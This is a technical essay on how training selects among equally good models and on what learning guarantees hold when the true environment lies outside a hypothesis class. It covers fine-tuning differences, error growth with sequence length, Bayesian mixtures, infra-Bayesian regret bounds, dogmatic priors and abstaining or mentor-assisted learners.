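| Extra training examples | Validation loss | Completions with equal counts | Range across runs |
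|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The validation losses are close, and the group that kept the counts equal most often has the lowest loss. Ordinary training therefore scored lower without doing any better on normal sentences. As with joint training in the previous section, this gives a lower bound on the selection term, here about 39 percentage points. The bound depends on the experimenters' choice to treat equal counts as the correct answer. The original training data does not determine which rule a model should keep once a prompt has broken the other.

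Reizinger and colleagues call this *functional non-identifiability*, because data from P do not determine the function the model computes. They associate this problem with the saturation regime, where even the test loss has many minimizers.

### Prompts that are merely rare

Real text is more varied than the artificial language, and almost any prompt has some small probability of occurring, so unlimited data would in principle determine the right response to every prompt. But rare prompts affect the average loss so little that a model can respond badly to them and still have nearly the lowest possible loss. Reizinger and colleagues call this *ε-non-identifiability*, where ε is the permitted gap in expected log loss.

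They prove that it can affect *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a distribution that provably has this ability, where text comes from a mixture of simple random processes with hidden states. Then, only on prompts with n worked examples, they make the second most likely answer slightly more likely than the first. The altered model gives the wrong answer on every such prompt. Its extra loss is at most about log 2 times the probability of these prompts, and that probability falls exponentially as n grows. If each additional example halved the probability, 20 examples would bring the extra loss below one millionth of a nat.

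The same arithmetic applies to trained models. Suppose a model gives one token in 10,000 a probability about 150 times too low. This adds about 5 nats to the loss on each of those tokens but only 0.0005 nats to the average loss, one sixtieth of the standard error of E. Someone comparing total losses would not notice the failure, although it could be serious for a user whose prompts are all of the affected kind.

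Reizinger and colleagues write that language models often operate in the saturation regime, where pre-training loss has reached its minimum. The scaling laws don't support this claim taken literally, since Chinchilla's loss is about 0.16 nats above the estimated minimum. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), who introduced the term in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, consider the regime computationally challenging to reach on real large-scale data. But selection among equally good models does not require saturation, because a model that has not reached the minimum has an even larger set of equally good alternatives.

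### Identical predictions, different fine-tuning

Two models can compute the same function and still differ after further training. Reizinger and colleagues call this *parameter non-identifiability*. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, makes the same predictions with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), because both products are 1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second network therefore starts to learn a new task about 50 times as fast.

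Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters for language models. They used artificial text with a lowest possible pretraining loss they could calculate, which let them check that models had nearly reached it. Some of the text came from a random grammar, and the downstream tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on a model's internal representation of the text. One model with 235 million parameters had ordinary pretraining. Another had an added objective designed to harm downstream performance without raising the pretraining loss. A third, hypothetical model used the exact token probabilities as its representation.

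| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Harmful extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The model with a perfect pretraining loss did worst on both tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. Their advantage was 6.9 percentage points on text from the grammar but 2.0 points on the most realistic text, which the language model OPT generated. The effect may therefore be smaller for natural language than for text from the grammar.

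Liu and colleagues trace these differences to an implicit bias of the optimizer. A classifier that fits every label exactly can reach a loss of zero, where the gradients vanish and training stops. A language model's loss stays positive even at its minimum, because the next token is uncertain, so each batch of text keeps moving the weights. The researchers prove that, under smoothness conditions, this random movement gradually leads towards flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. In the experiments, models at flatter minima did better. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had 55.7% accuracy, while the harmed model, whose minimum was more than twice as sharp, had 50.2%.

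For the first two kinds of artificial text, the downstream inputs came from the same distribution as the pretraining text, so the differences did not require a shift in the inputs. They arose because the downstream classifier used the model's internal representation, which the pretraining loss does not determine. A selection term for language models has to cover the whole pipeline, including any training after pretraining.

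Fine-tuning can also select among behaviours directly. It usually involves far fewer examples than pretraining, so a large model can often fit them all, and several behaviours may be consistent with them, as in the 100 BERT runs that handled word order very differently. The fine-tuning method matters too. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Kirk and colleagues of fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Reinforcement learning worked better on unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied text. The two methods use different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate a choice among equally good minimizers of one loss.

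### Errors that grow with length

The strongest argument for blaming misspecification concerns text that the model itself generates. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training data. The same thing happens in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. A self-driving car that copies a human driver may drift slightly off course and then face situations the driver never encountered.

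Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how such errors depend on H, the number of tokens in a sequence. They measure the difference between the model's sequences and real ones by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = ∫ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities of whole sequences under the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. If D is 0.1, the average quality of generated text on any scale from 0 to 1 is at most 0.1 below that of real text.

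When the class F is finite and contains the true distribution, next-token prediction from n independent sequences gives a D² of at most 2·log(|F|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Sequence length does not appear in this bound, which comes from earlier work by Foster and colleagues. When the truth is outside F, Rohatgi and colleagues need another condition: no model in F may give any next token less than 1/W of its true probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is then at most a constant times

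log(|F|/δ)/n + log W · log(1/δ)/n + (H · log W/δ) · D²_min

where D²_min is the squared distance for the best model in F. The first two terms vanish with enough data. The third does not, and it can be H times as large as the error of the best model, or more.

An example shows why length matters. Suppose documents have 1,000 tokens, and 1% of them are in an unusual style that the first token reveals. Model A is exactly right on the other 99% but gives every later token of an unusual document half its true probability. Model B handles both styles but has a 0.5% chance of producing a wrong token at every step. A's extra log loss is about 0.01 · 1,000 · log 2, or 6.9 nats per document, while B's is about 5.0 nats. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors B, even though 99% of the documents A generates are free of errors, compared with only 0.7% of B's. With documents of 100 tokens,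 training would still favor B, but 61% of its documents would be free of errors, compared with still 99% of A's.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for next-token prediction with log loss, this dependence on H and log W is unavoidable in the worst case, even with unlimited data. They also prove that, for some classes, every method that fits sequences one step at a time has an expected D² of at least a constant times H · D²_min. This theorem assumes separate parameters at each position, unlike real transformers, and its construction has a D²_min of only 2^(−H). For 20 tokens that is about one in a million, so 20 times that is still tiny. The growth also disappears if the best model is close to the truth in χ² divergence, a stricter measure that heavily penalizes giving real sequences far too little probability, but Model A is very far from the truth by this measure.

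A different learning method, the *ρ-estimator*, can avoid the growth. It compares models on whole sequences and replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1. An unusual document can then count against A by at most 1, so the method prefers A. For sequences of any length, its error is at most a constant times D²_min plus a term that vanishes with more data. However, it requires an impractical search over pairs of models. For a simple class of models whose outputs depend linearly on fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to this guarantee.

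Misspecification causes the problem in the example, but whether the loss counts as conflict or selection depends on the tolerance. With unlimited data, training returns B exactly, the tolerance is zero and the near-optimal set contains only B, so the loss is conflict. But A is worse than B by only about 0.002 nats per token. The data term alone left Chinchilla about 0.075 nats above the best model of its size. With a tolerance that wide, A would also be near-optimal, and the same loss would be selection. These results concern constructed worst cases, so they do not establish how much of the error in real generated text arises this way.

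## What do agent theorists guarantee when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class?

In language models, errors can grow with the length of a text when no model in the class matches the true distribution. Theorists who study idealized agents expect this situation, called non-realizability, to be normal. Some of their guarantees compare an agent's predictions with those of the best hypothesis in its class. Others apply to hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, and compare the agent's reward with what the best plan could guarantee if the rest of the environment behaved as badly as possible. Whether either kind of guarantee limits selection error is a separate question.

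### Can an agent model a world that contains it?

MIRI doubted that an agent can model its own world exactly because the model would be too large. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds a logical obstacle. If an agent could always compute its next action in advance, it could adopt the policy of doing the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

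A comment on the article *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions how much this matters, since a learner may not need to simulate a hypothesis to identify it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every point is connected to every other, or the size of the largest group in which no two points are connected. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But a learner that can choose its own test case only needs to ask about a network of n points that are all connected to each other, for which the first function returns n and the second returns 1. A reply accepts the logic but calls such cases contrived, and says it is extremely implausible that a class could be practical to specify, feasible to learn and still contain an exact description of the universe.

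A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight and updates the weights as evidence arrives. Its prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment a positive weight. Many guarantees depend on this condition. For example, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives upper bounds on the probability that an AI system's action causes harm, and these bounds require a positive prior weight on the true theory.

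Kalai and Lehrer introduced the term "grain of truth" in game theory in 1993. Players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is hard to satisfy because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so the class of strategies has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructed a large class with this property. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended the result, and its class contains every computable strategy.

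Both works use a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. If an agent does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the oracle can answer at random, so each action has a probability of 1/2 and a prediction of 1/2 is correct. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. Under the paper's assumptions, these agents' beliefs become indistinguishable from the true universe, including their own behaviour.

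These results show that consistent self-prediction is logically possible, but not that a real agent can achieve it. The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct are only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can approximate them more and more closely, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is.

### What a Bayesian mixture guarantees on any sequence

Without a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent still has one guarantee that needs no assumption about the environment. Suppose it predicts a sequence x one symbol at a time. Hypothesis k has prior weight w_k and gives the whole sequence a probability of ν_k(x). The agent predicts with the mixture

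ξ(x) = w_1ν_1(x) + w_2ν_2(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w_kν_k(x) for every k. The log loss on one symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave it. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to ξ(x), so the total loss over the sequence is −log₂ ξ(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν_k(x) + log₂(1/w_k)

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over its prior weight. For a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 bits on any sequence of any length, or at most 0.0001 bits per symbol over a million symbols. Wilson's bound on the risk of a single predictor contains a similar logarithm but requires independent examples from one distribution, whereas the mixture bound holds even if an adversary chooses every symbol.

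If the true environment is in the class, the agent's total loss stays within a fixed number of bits of what it would have been had the agent known the truth from the start. If the truth is outside the class, the bound guarantees only that the agent will predict about as well as its best hypothesis, so the approximation error remains. It doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs will settle or that its decisions will be good.

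### Confident beliefs in a wrong model

When observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a misspecified agent usually becomes certain of the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is also the one with the lowest expected log loss. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general result of this kind in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which an outcome has a true probability of 2/3, but the agent considers only 4/5 and 1/2. The divergence is about 0.049 nats for 4/5 and 0.057 nats for 1/2, so the agent becomes certain of 4/5.

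The closest hypothesis by this measure can still lead to the worse decision. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if the outcome occurs and loses $3 if it does not. An agent that is certain the outcome has probability 4/5 expects to gain 20 cents per bet and accepts every time, but it loses 33 cents per bet on average. An agent that believed the other, more distant hypothesis would have declined.

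If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, a misspecified agent's beliefs end up confined to a set of hypotheses, and gave an example in which they do not converge to any fixed distribution over that set.

In a standard example, an agent models a fair coin as having a probability of heads of either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal prior weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The log odds therefore follow an unbiased random walk, moving up or down by log 3 with equal probability. After 100 flips, the agent has a 76% chance of being more than 98% certain of one of the two hypotheses. After 10,000 flips, the chance is about 98%. But the walk keeps returning to zero, so the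 agent will change its mind infinitely often.

The mixture bound holds throughout, so the mixture's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better hypothesis. Each hypothesis has an average loss of about 1.21 bits per flip, whereas always predicting 1/2 would give an average loss of exactly 1 bit. The agent predicts 1/2 before the first flip, because its prior weights are equal, but moves away from that prediction as soon as it starts to learn.

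Giordano (2025) describes the same problem with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, and argues that it is not entirely contrived. When statisticians use Bayesian methods to choose variables for a linear regression, small chance differences in the data can also produce near-certainty about the wrong set.

Enlarging the class can solve the problem. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an agent that considers only coins with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and notes that the problem disappears if the agent also considers every value in between. This works because the larger class contains the fair coin, so it is not an option for an agent that cannot represent its environment exactly.

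### Runs that double in length

Even a class that contains every possible bias of a coin can fail badly when the data are not independent flips. If an agent considers all biases equally likely at first, then after h heads in n flips it predicts another head with a probability of

(h + 1)/(n + 2)

If heads and tails alternate, the prediction from Laplace's rule of succession approaches 1/2, the best that any fixed bias can do. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also considers a sequence with runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on).

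After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven flips, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9. The next eight flips are all tails. At the end of every later run, the agent puts about 2/3 on the outcome that is about to stop, and it keeps favouring that outcome for about the first third of the next run. Because the runs keep doubling in length, these periods of error keep getting longer.

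The agent still does well compared with the hypotheses in its class. After n flips, Laplace's rule has lost at most log₂(n + 1) bits more than the best fixed bias. After 1,023 flips, when the run of 512 tails ends, the agent has lost about 944 bits in total, and the best fixed bias, chosen with hindsight, has lost about 939. The agent did almost as well as its class allowed, but every hypothesis in the class predicted poorly. If the agent had also considered the doubling rule, with a prior weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, its total loss could never have exceeded 100 bits.

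An agent with a much larger hypothesis class can sometimes learn a pattern in a sequence that lies outside the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about an idealized agent that considers all computable sequences. If every second bit is 1 and the others follow any pattern, even one that no program can produce, the agent's predictions for the regular bits converge to 1. It was left open whether the agent would also learn the right probability if the regular bits were slightly noisy. The essay argues that any good theory of learning should easily handle such a simple regularity, and that no agent should need a model of the irregular bits to learn it.

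### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, builds such partial knowledge into the hypotheses. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, presented it as a way to handle environments outside what an agent can consider. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is 1" is the set of all distributions with that property, whatever they imply about the other bits.

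The agent has no probabilities for choosing among the members of a set, a situation known as *Knightian uncertainty*. It judges each plan by the worst case. If Ψ is the set and f is the reward from a plan, the plan's value is

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

and the agent chooses the plan with the highest value.

A betting game from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows the difference this makes. The game has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor that can foresee both the answers and the agent's bets chooses which question to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline, and it wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong.

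A Bayesian agent believes it has an even chance of winning and expects to gain ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = 0.05 dollars, so it bets. But its planned answers to the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, the predictor asks a question that the agent will get wrong. The average result is ¼ · 1.10 − ¾ · 1 = −0.475 dollars per round.

Changing the prior doesn't help as long as the agent assumes that its bet affects neither the answers nor the choice of question. Under any distribution that fits this assumption, or any mixture of such distributions, at least one of yes and no has a probability of 1/2 or more once the agent knows the question. Some bet therefore has an expected gain of at least 5 cents, so the agent keeps betting however much it loses.

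An infra-Bayesian agent can use the whole set of these distributions as one hypothesis. If it plans to bet yes on both questions, the worst case is that the predictor asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, which gives an expected result of −0.475. Every other pair of bets has a similar worst case, while declining is worth zero under every distribution. The agent therefore declines, even though for each distribution there is a profitable bet.

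The example is limited as an argument against Bayesianism in general, because a Bayesian could also avoid the loss by considering the hypothesis that the predictor responds to its bets, which is true here. The infra-Bayesian agent is safer because it doesn't have to describe how the predictor chooses. But if the questions are chosen at random, an agent that always declines gives up 5 cents per round.

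The agent needs a special rule for updating on new evidence because, if it updated each distribution in the set separately, it might abandon a plan that it had correctly judged best in advance. To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism attaches a scale λ and an offset b to each distribution μ, and the value of a plan under μ is λE_μ[f] + b. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an observation rules out some course of events, the update adds the expected reward from that course to b instead of discarding it. If the hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

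### A regret bound for partial models

A learning agent needs many such hypotheses and a guarantee that it will eventually do well whichever one is true. Theorists measure its performance by *regret*, which is how much less reward it gets than some benchmark.

The basic argument is simple when each round is a separate decision. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that some action has an expected loss of at most c per round, whatever else happens. The agent plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others more and more rarely. Because it keeps trying the good action, that action's average stays at about c or less, so the agent soon abandons any action whose average rises well above c. The agent's average loss therefore ends up at about c or less, even if an adversary controls everything that the hypothesis leaves open.

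*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds for a much wider range of problems. In one, the agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. A hypothesis M assigns to each step, state and action a set of possible distributions over the reward and the next state. Nature can choose any distribution in the set each time, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened before.

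Let V(M) be the highest expected reward per episode that any policy can guarantee if nature makes the worst choices that M allows. The regret is

T · V(M) − (expected total reward over T episodes)

for the worst environment consistent with M. Appel and Kosoy prove that a single algorithm keeps this regret to the order of

H · √(S³AT)

for every such M, apart from logarithmic factors. They also assume a limit on rewards: for each M, nature has some permitted way of behaving under which the expected reward for the rest of an episode never exceeds 1.

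The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. Under the best earlier bound, which grew as T^(2/3), halving it took eight times as many. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, the formula gives an average regret of 0.1 per episode after about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem requires the real environment to be consistent with at least one hypothesis in the class. This is a weaker form of realizability than a grain of truth, because the hypothesis can leave most of the environment undescribed. Appel and Kosoy mention a household robot whose hypotheses give exact probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how people behave.

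The benchmark V(M) is also weaker than the usual one, which is the reward of the best policy in hindsight. The usual benchmark is too demanding here because regret against it grows exponentially with episode length in some environments of this type. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T.

Part of the agent theorists' method resembles a Bayesian mixture. For a finite class, they set up a kind of prediction market with one bettor per hypothesis, and the agent uses the market's odds as its forecast. A bettor gains wealth when the odds stray from what its hypothesis allows. If the odds kept straying from what the true hypothesis allows, its bettor would eventually gain more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible, so the odds cannot stray for long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total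 error over all rounds, however many there are, is at most ln(2|F|/δ), where |F| is the number of hypotheses. The error in each round is the expected squared Hellinger distance between the forecast and the nearest distribution that the true hypothesis allows. For 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total is at most about 75.

Other recent work makes similar assumptions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with a fixed but unknown set of distributions over outcomes. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the agent only makes predictions, and each prediction can name several possible labels. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypothesis class, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N or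 proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) bounds the number of mistakes on any sequence consistent with one of its hypotheses, which allow several labels.

The first working agents are much more limited than the theory. Aryal and colleagues implemented an infra-Bayesian agent for problems in which the environment has no changing state. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. The prototype was small and the problems were simple, so this result is not evidence about agents in complex environments.

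### How informative does a true hypothesis have to be?

Any class can satisfy the theorem's main condition by including the hypothesis that anything can happen. That hypothesis is true in every environment, but V(M) is then the reward in the worst environment imaginable, so the guarantee is empty. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will do at least about as well as the most optimistic of its true hypotheses allows, so the guarantee is stronger when the true hypotheses are more informative. In the betting game, an agent that also considered the hypothesis that questions are chosen at random could therefore learn to bet profitably when they were.

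*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how an agent can meet its guarantee and still behave foolishly. In its example, a bad observation adds 3 to the loss and a good one adds nothing, while a wasteful action adds a further 1 and never helps. Each hypothesis gives only a range for the probability of a bad observation. The example's policy takes the wasteful action for as long as bad and good observations strictly alternate and, once the pattern breaks, never takes it again.

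If the range extends to 1, the worst case is a bad observation in every round, with a loss of 3 per round. Alternating observations would cause an average loss of 1.5, plus 1 for the wasteful action, which is still less than 3, so the adversary would not choose them. If the range stops below 1, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely. The policy therefore has almost no regret under any hypothesis. But in a real environment that alternated, it would take the wasteful action forever.

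A more detailed class can rule out such habits without describing the environment completely. Suppose bad observations occur exactly in the rounds whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61% of them. A simple hypothesis that captures part of this pattern is that every fourth and every ninth round is good, and anything can happen in the rest. Under this hypothesis, an agent that never takes the wasteful action has an average cost of at most 2, because at most two thirds of rounds are bad. If the adversary produced the full pattern, an agent that took the wasteful action whenever it saw that pattern would have an average cost of about 2.8. Its regret would be large, so an agent with low regret on this hypothesis cannot have that habit.

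The essay also considers adding hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be on average, and finds that they do not solve the problem. Such a limit must specify a period to average over. An environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations, like the doubling coin sequence, will eventually violate any informative limit with a fixed period. The essay concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", although better than those of classical theory. It leaves open whether a class small enough for an agent to store could contain a sufficiently informative hypothesis for every environment the agent is likely to meet.

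## Do those guarantees limit the error that comes from selection?

A sceptic can accept every theorem about non-realizable environments and still doubt that the theorems address the failures seen in practice. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Results on non-realizability compare a learner with the best hypothesis in its class, on the data that the learner meets.
2. Models often fail under distribution shift because training chose badly among hypotheses that fit its data equally well.
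3. The results therefore limit an error that is often not the largest one.

This is a good argument about models that stop learning at deployment, but it is weaker for agents that keep learning. It also leaves out a part of agent theory that deals with selection directly, by making the learner hold back when its hypotheses disagree.

### Learning after deployment

The bound for Bayesian mixtures fits the sceptic's description, because it compares the mixture with the best hypothesis in the class. But it holds on any sequence, including one that starts with data from P and continues with data from Q. If the agent still receives correct answers after deployment, the bound covers the deployment period too.

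In Example A, the label is x_1, and the features x_1 and x_2 are equal in training but independent in deployment. Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to the rules y = x_1 and y = x_2 and predicts the average of the two. Training leaves these weights unchanged because both rules make the same predictions in training. The agent's expected squared error on the first deployment case is 1/2. If it then sees the right answer, it drops the false rule and makes no more errors. A model with fixed weights has the same expected error on every case, for a total of 500 over a thousand cases.

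The infra-Bayesian regret bound of Appel and Kosoy also covers the whole period when the agent acts. It applies to episodes that each start afresh, so the agent can test its hypotheses and recover from mistakes. These guarantees therefore limit selection error when the agent gets feedback and its mistakes are recoverable. If a model gets no feedback after training, "the data that the learner meets" are the training data, and the sceptic's first premise is correct.

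### Actions the agent never tries

An agent learns only from the actions it takes. If the true environment is in its class, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth *on policy*, meaning it learns to predict what follows from its own way of acting. A footnote in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that the agent may keep wrong beliefs about what would have happened under a different policy. Here, P is the experience the agent's policy produces and Q is the experience another policy would produce. Hypotheses that agree on P can disagree completely on Q.

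The choice among equally accurate models matters in planning. *Agnostic System Identification* (2012) describes the usual indirect method of control, which is to learn a model of the system and then look for a policy that is near-optimal in the model. That policy may lead to states that the data barely cover, where equally accurate models make different predictions.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage this can do. They studied AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent whose class contains every computable environment. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all these environments, and let π be any policy that a program can carry out. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter give the agent the beliefs

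ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

and call the corresponding prior *dogmatic*. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so no evidence can change their relative weights. These stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent values any departure from π at no more than ε/(1 + ε). It therefore follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so.

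With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% certain that a departure would be disastrous and values it at 0.09 or less. If one lever gives a reward of 0.2 on every pull and another gives 1, such a prior can keep the agent on the worse lever forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent that should predict bits sticks to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

The class contains the true environment, so misspecification does not cause this failure. The agent also predicts well. Its beliefs give every sequence at least 1/20 of the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is at most 4.3 bits higher than ξ's. The agent loses a reward of 0.8 on each pull because its prior favours a false hypothesis over a true one that fits its experience equally well.

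The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over the class. Its proof pairs each environment with a second one that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π but punishes any departure from it. The proof then gives the second environment much more weight than the first.

It is hard to state a rule that excludes such a prior, even if nobody would choose it and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. Priors of this type come from a choice of programming language and give more weight to shorter programs in that language. A rule could require a language into which ordinary programs translate easily, but the dogmatic language would satisfy it, because with ε = 0.1 it needs only four extra bits to run any ordinary program.

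The result also has exceptions. If the agent cares only about its next reward, threats about the future can't deter it, and AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction. If the class contains only environments in which every state stays reachable, and the agent looks further and further ahead, a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally. Otherwise, adding an exploration rule can remove the agent's dependence on its prior. Leike and Hutter warn that the known rule requires actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

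### How often is selection the cause?

There is good evidence for the sceptic's second premise in the cases of satellite images, unfamiliar visual noise and misleading word overlap. There is little for census and traffic records, where conflict is the more likely cause of most large losses. The evidence therefore justifies "often" but not "usually".

Even if both premises always held, the conclusion would apply only to guarantees that compare a learner with its best hypothesis. Agent theorists have also studied learners that avoid choosing among equally good hypotheses.

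### Predicting only when all hypotheses agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework for settings such as reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect which examples it sees. A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know", but every prediction it makes must be correct.

For a finite class F that contains the truth, the learner can predict when all the hypotheses that fit the data so far agree, and abstain otherwise. After each abstention it sees the right answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports that this learner makes no mistakes and abstains at most |F| − 1 times. With the two rules y = x_1 and y = x_2, it abstains once, on the first case where the features differ, and the answer shows which rule is right, so it never has to guess which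 one to select.

A learner that must be certain before it predicts can need exponentially many examples. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a class in which exactly one string of n bits has a positive label. A learner that predicts "negative" until it sees the positive string makes only one mistake, but a KWIK learner may not be certain until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is 1,048,575 for strings of 20 bits.

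Allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce the maximum number of abstentions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) mentions a relaxed framework from Sayedi and colleagues (2010) that permits a fixed number of mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, two possible labels and one permitted mistake. When at least 32 hypotheses support each label, the learner abstains, and the correct label then eliminates at least 32 of them. Otherwise, it predicts the majority label. If that prediction is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses remain, and the learner can abstain on every later disagreement. It abstains at most 61 times, compared with up to 999 times if no mistakes were allowed.

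All these guarantees hold only if the class contains the true rule. Suppose the true rule in Example A is y = x_1 + x_3, where x_3 is always 0 in training and neither hypothesis uses it. On the deployment input (1, 1, 5), both hypotheses predict 1, but the right answer is 6. Because the hypotheses agree, the learner confidently predicts 1. Requiring agreement protects against choosing a bad hypothesis from the class, but not against an error that every hypothesis in the class shares.

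Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, dropped the assumption that the learner can represent its environment without error. Under their new definition, an efficient model learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but they found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. *Online Learning with Abstention* handles non-realizable problems by bounding regret instead of counting mistakes. Regret is again a comparison with a benchmark, so the learner is no longer guaranteed to be right whenever it predicts.

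### Pessimism and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extends the idea to agents that act in general environments. Its agent keeps the most probable world-models, enough to cover a fraction β of the total posterior weight. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The agent can therefore reject an action because one of these models predicts a bad outcome, even if the action looks good in all the others.

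Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can ask a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust, to act in its place. To decide whether to ask, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world-model. It asks the mentor to act when that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

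Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. Let μ be the true environment, w(μ) its prior weight, and μ_E a twin that matches μ until E happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Let c_E be the twin's prior weight divided by w(μ). The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ))

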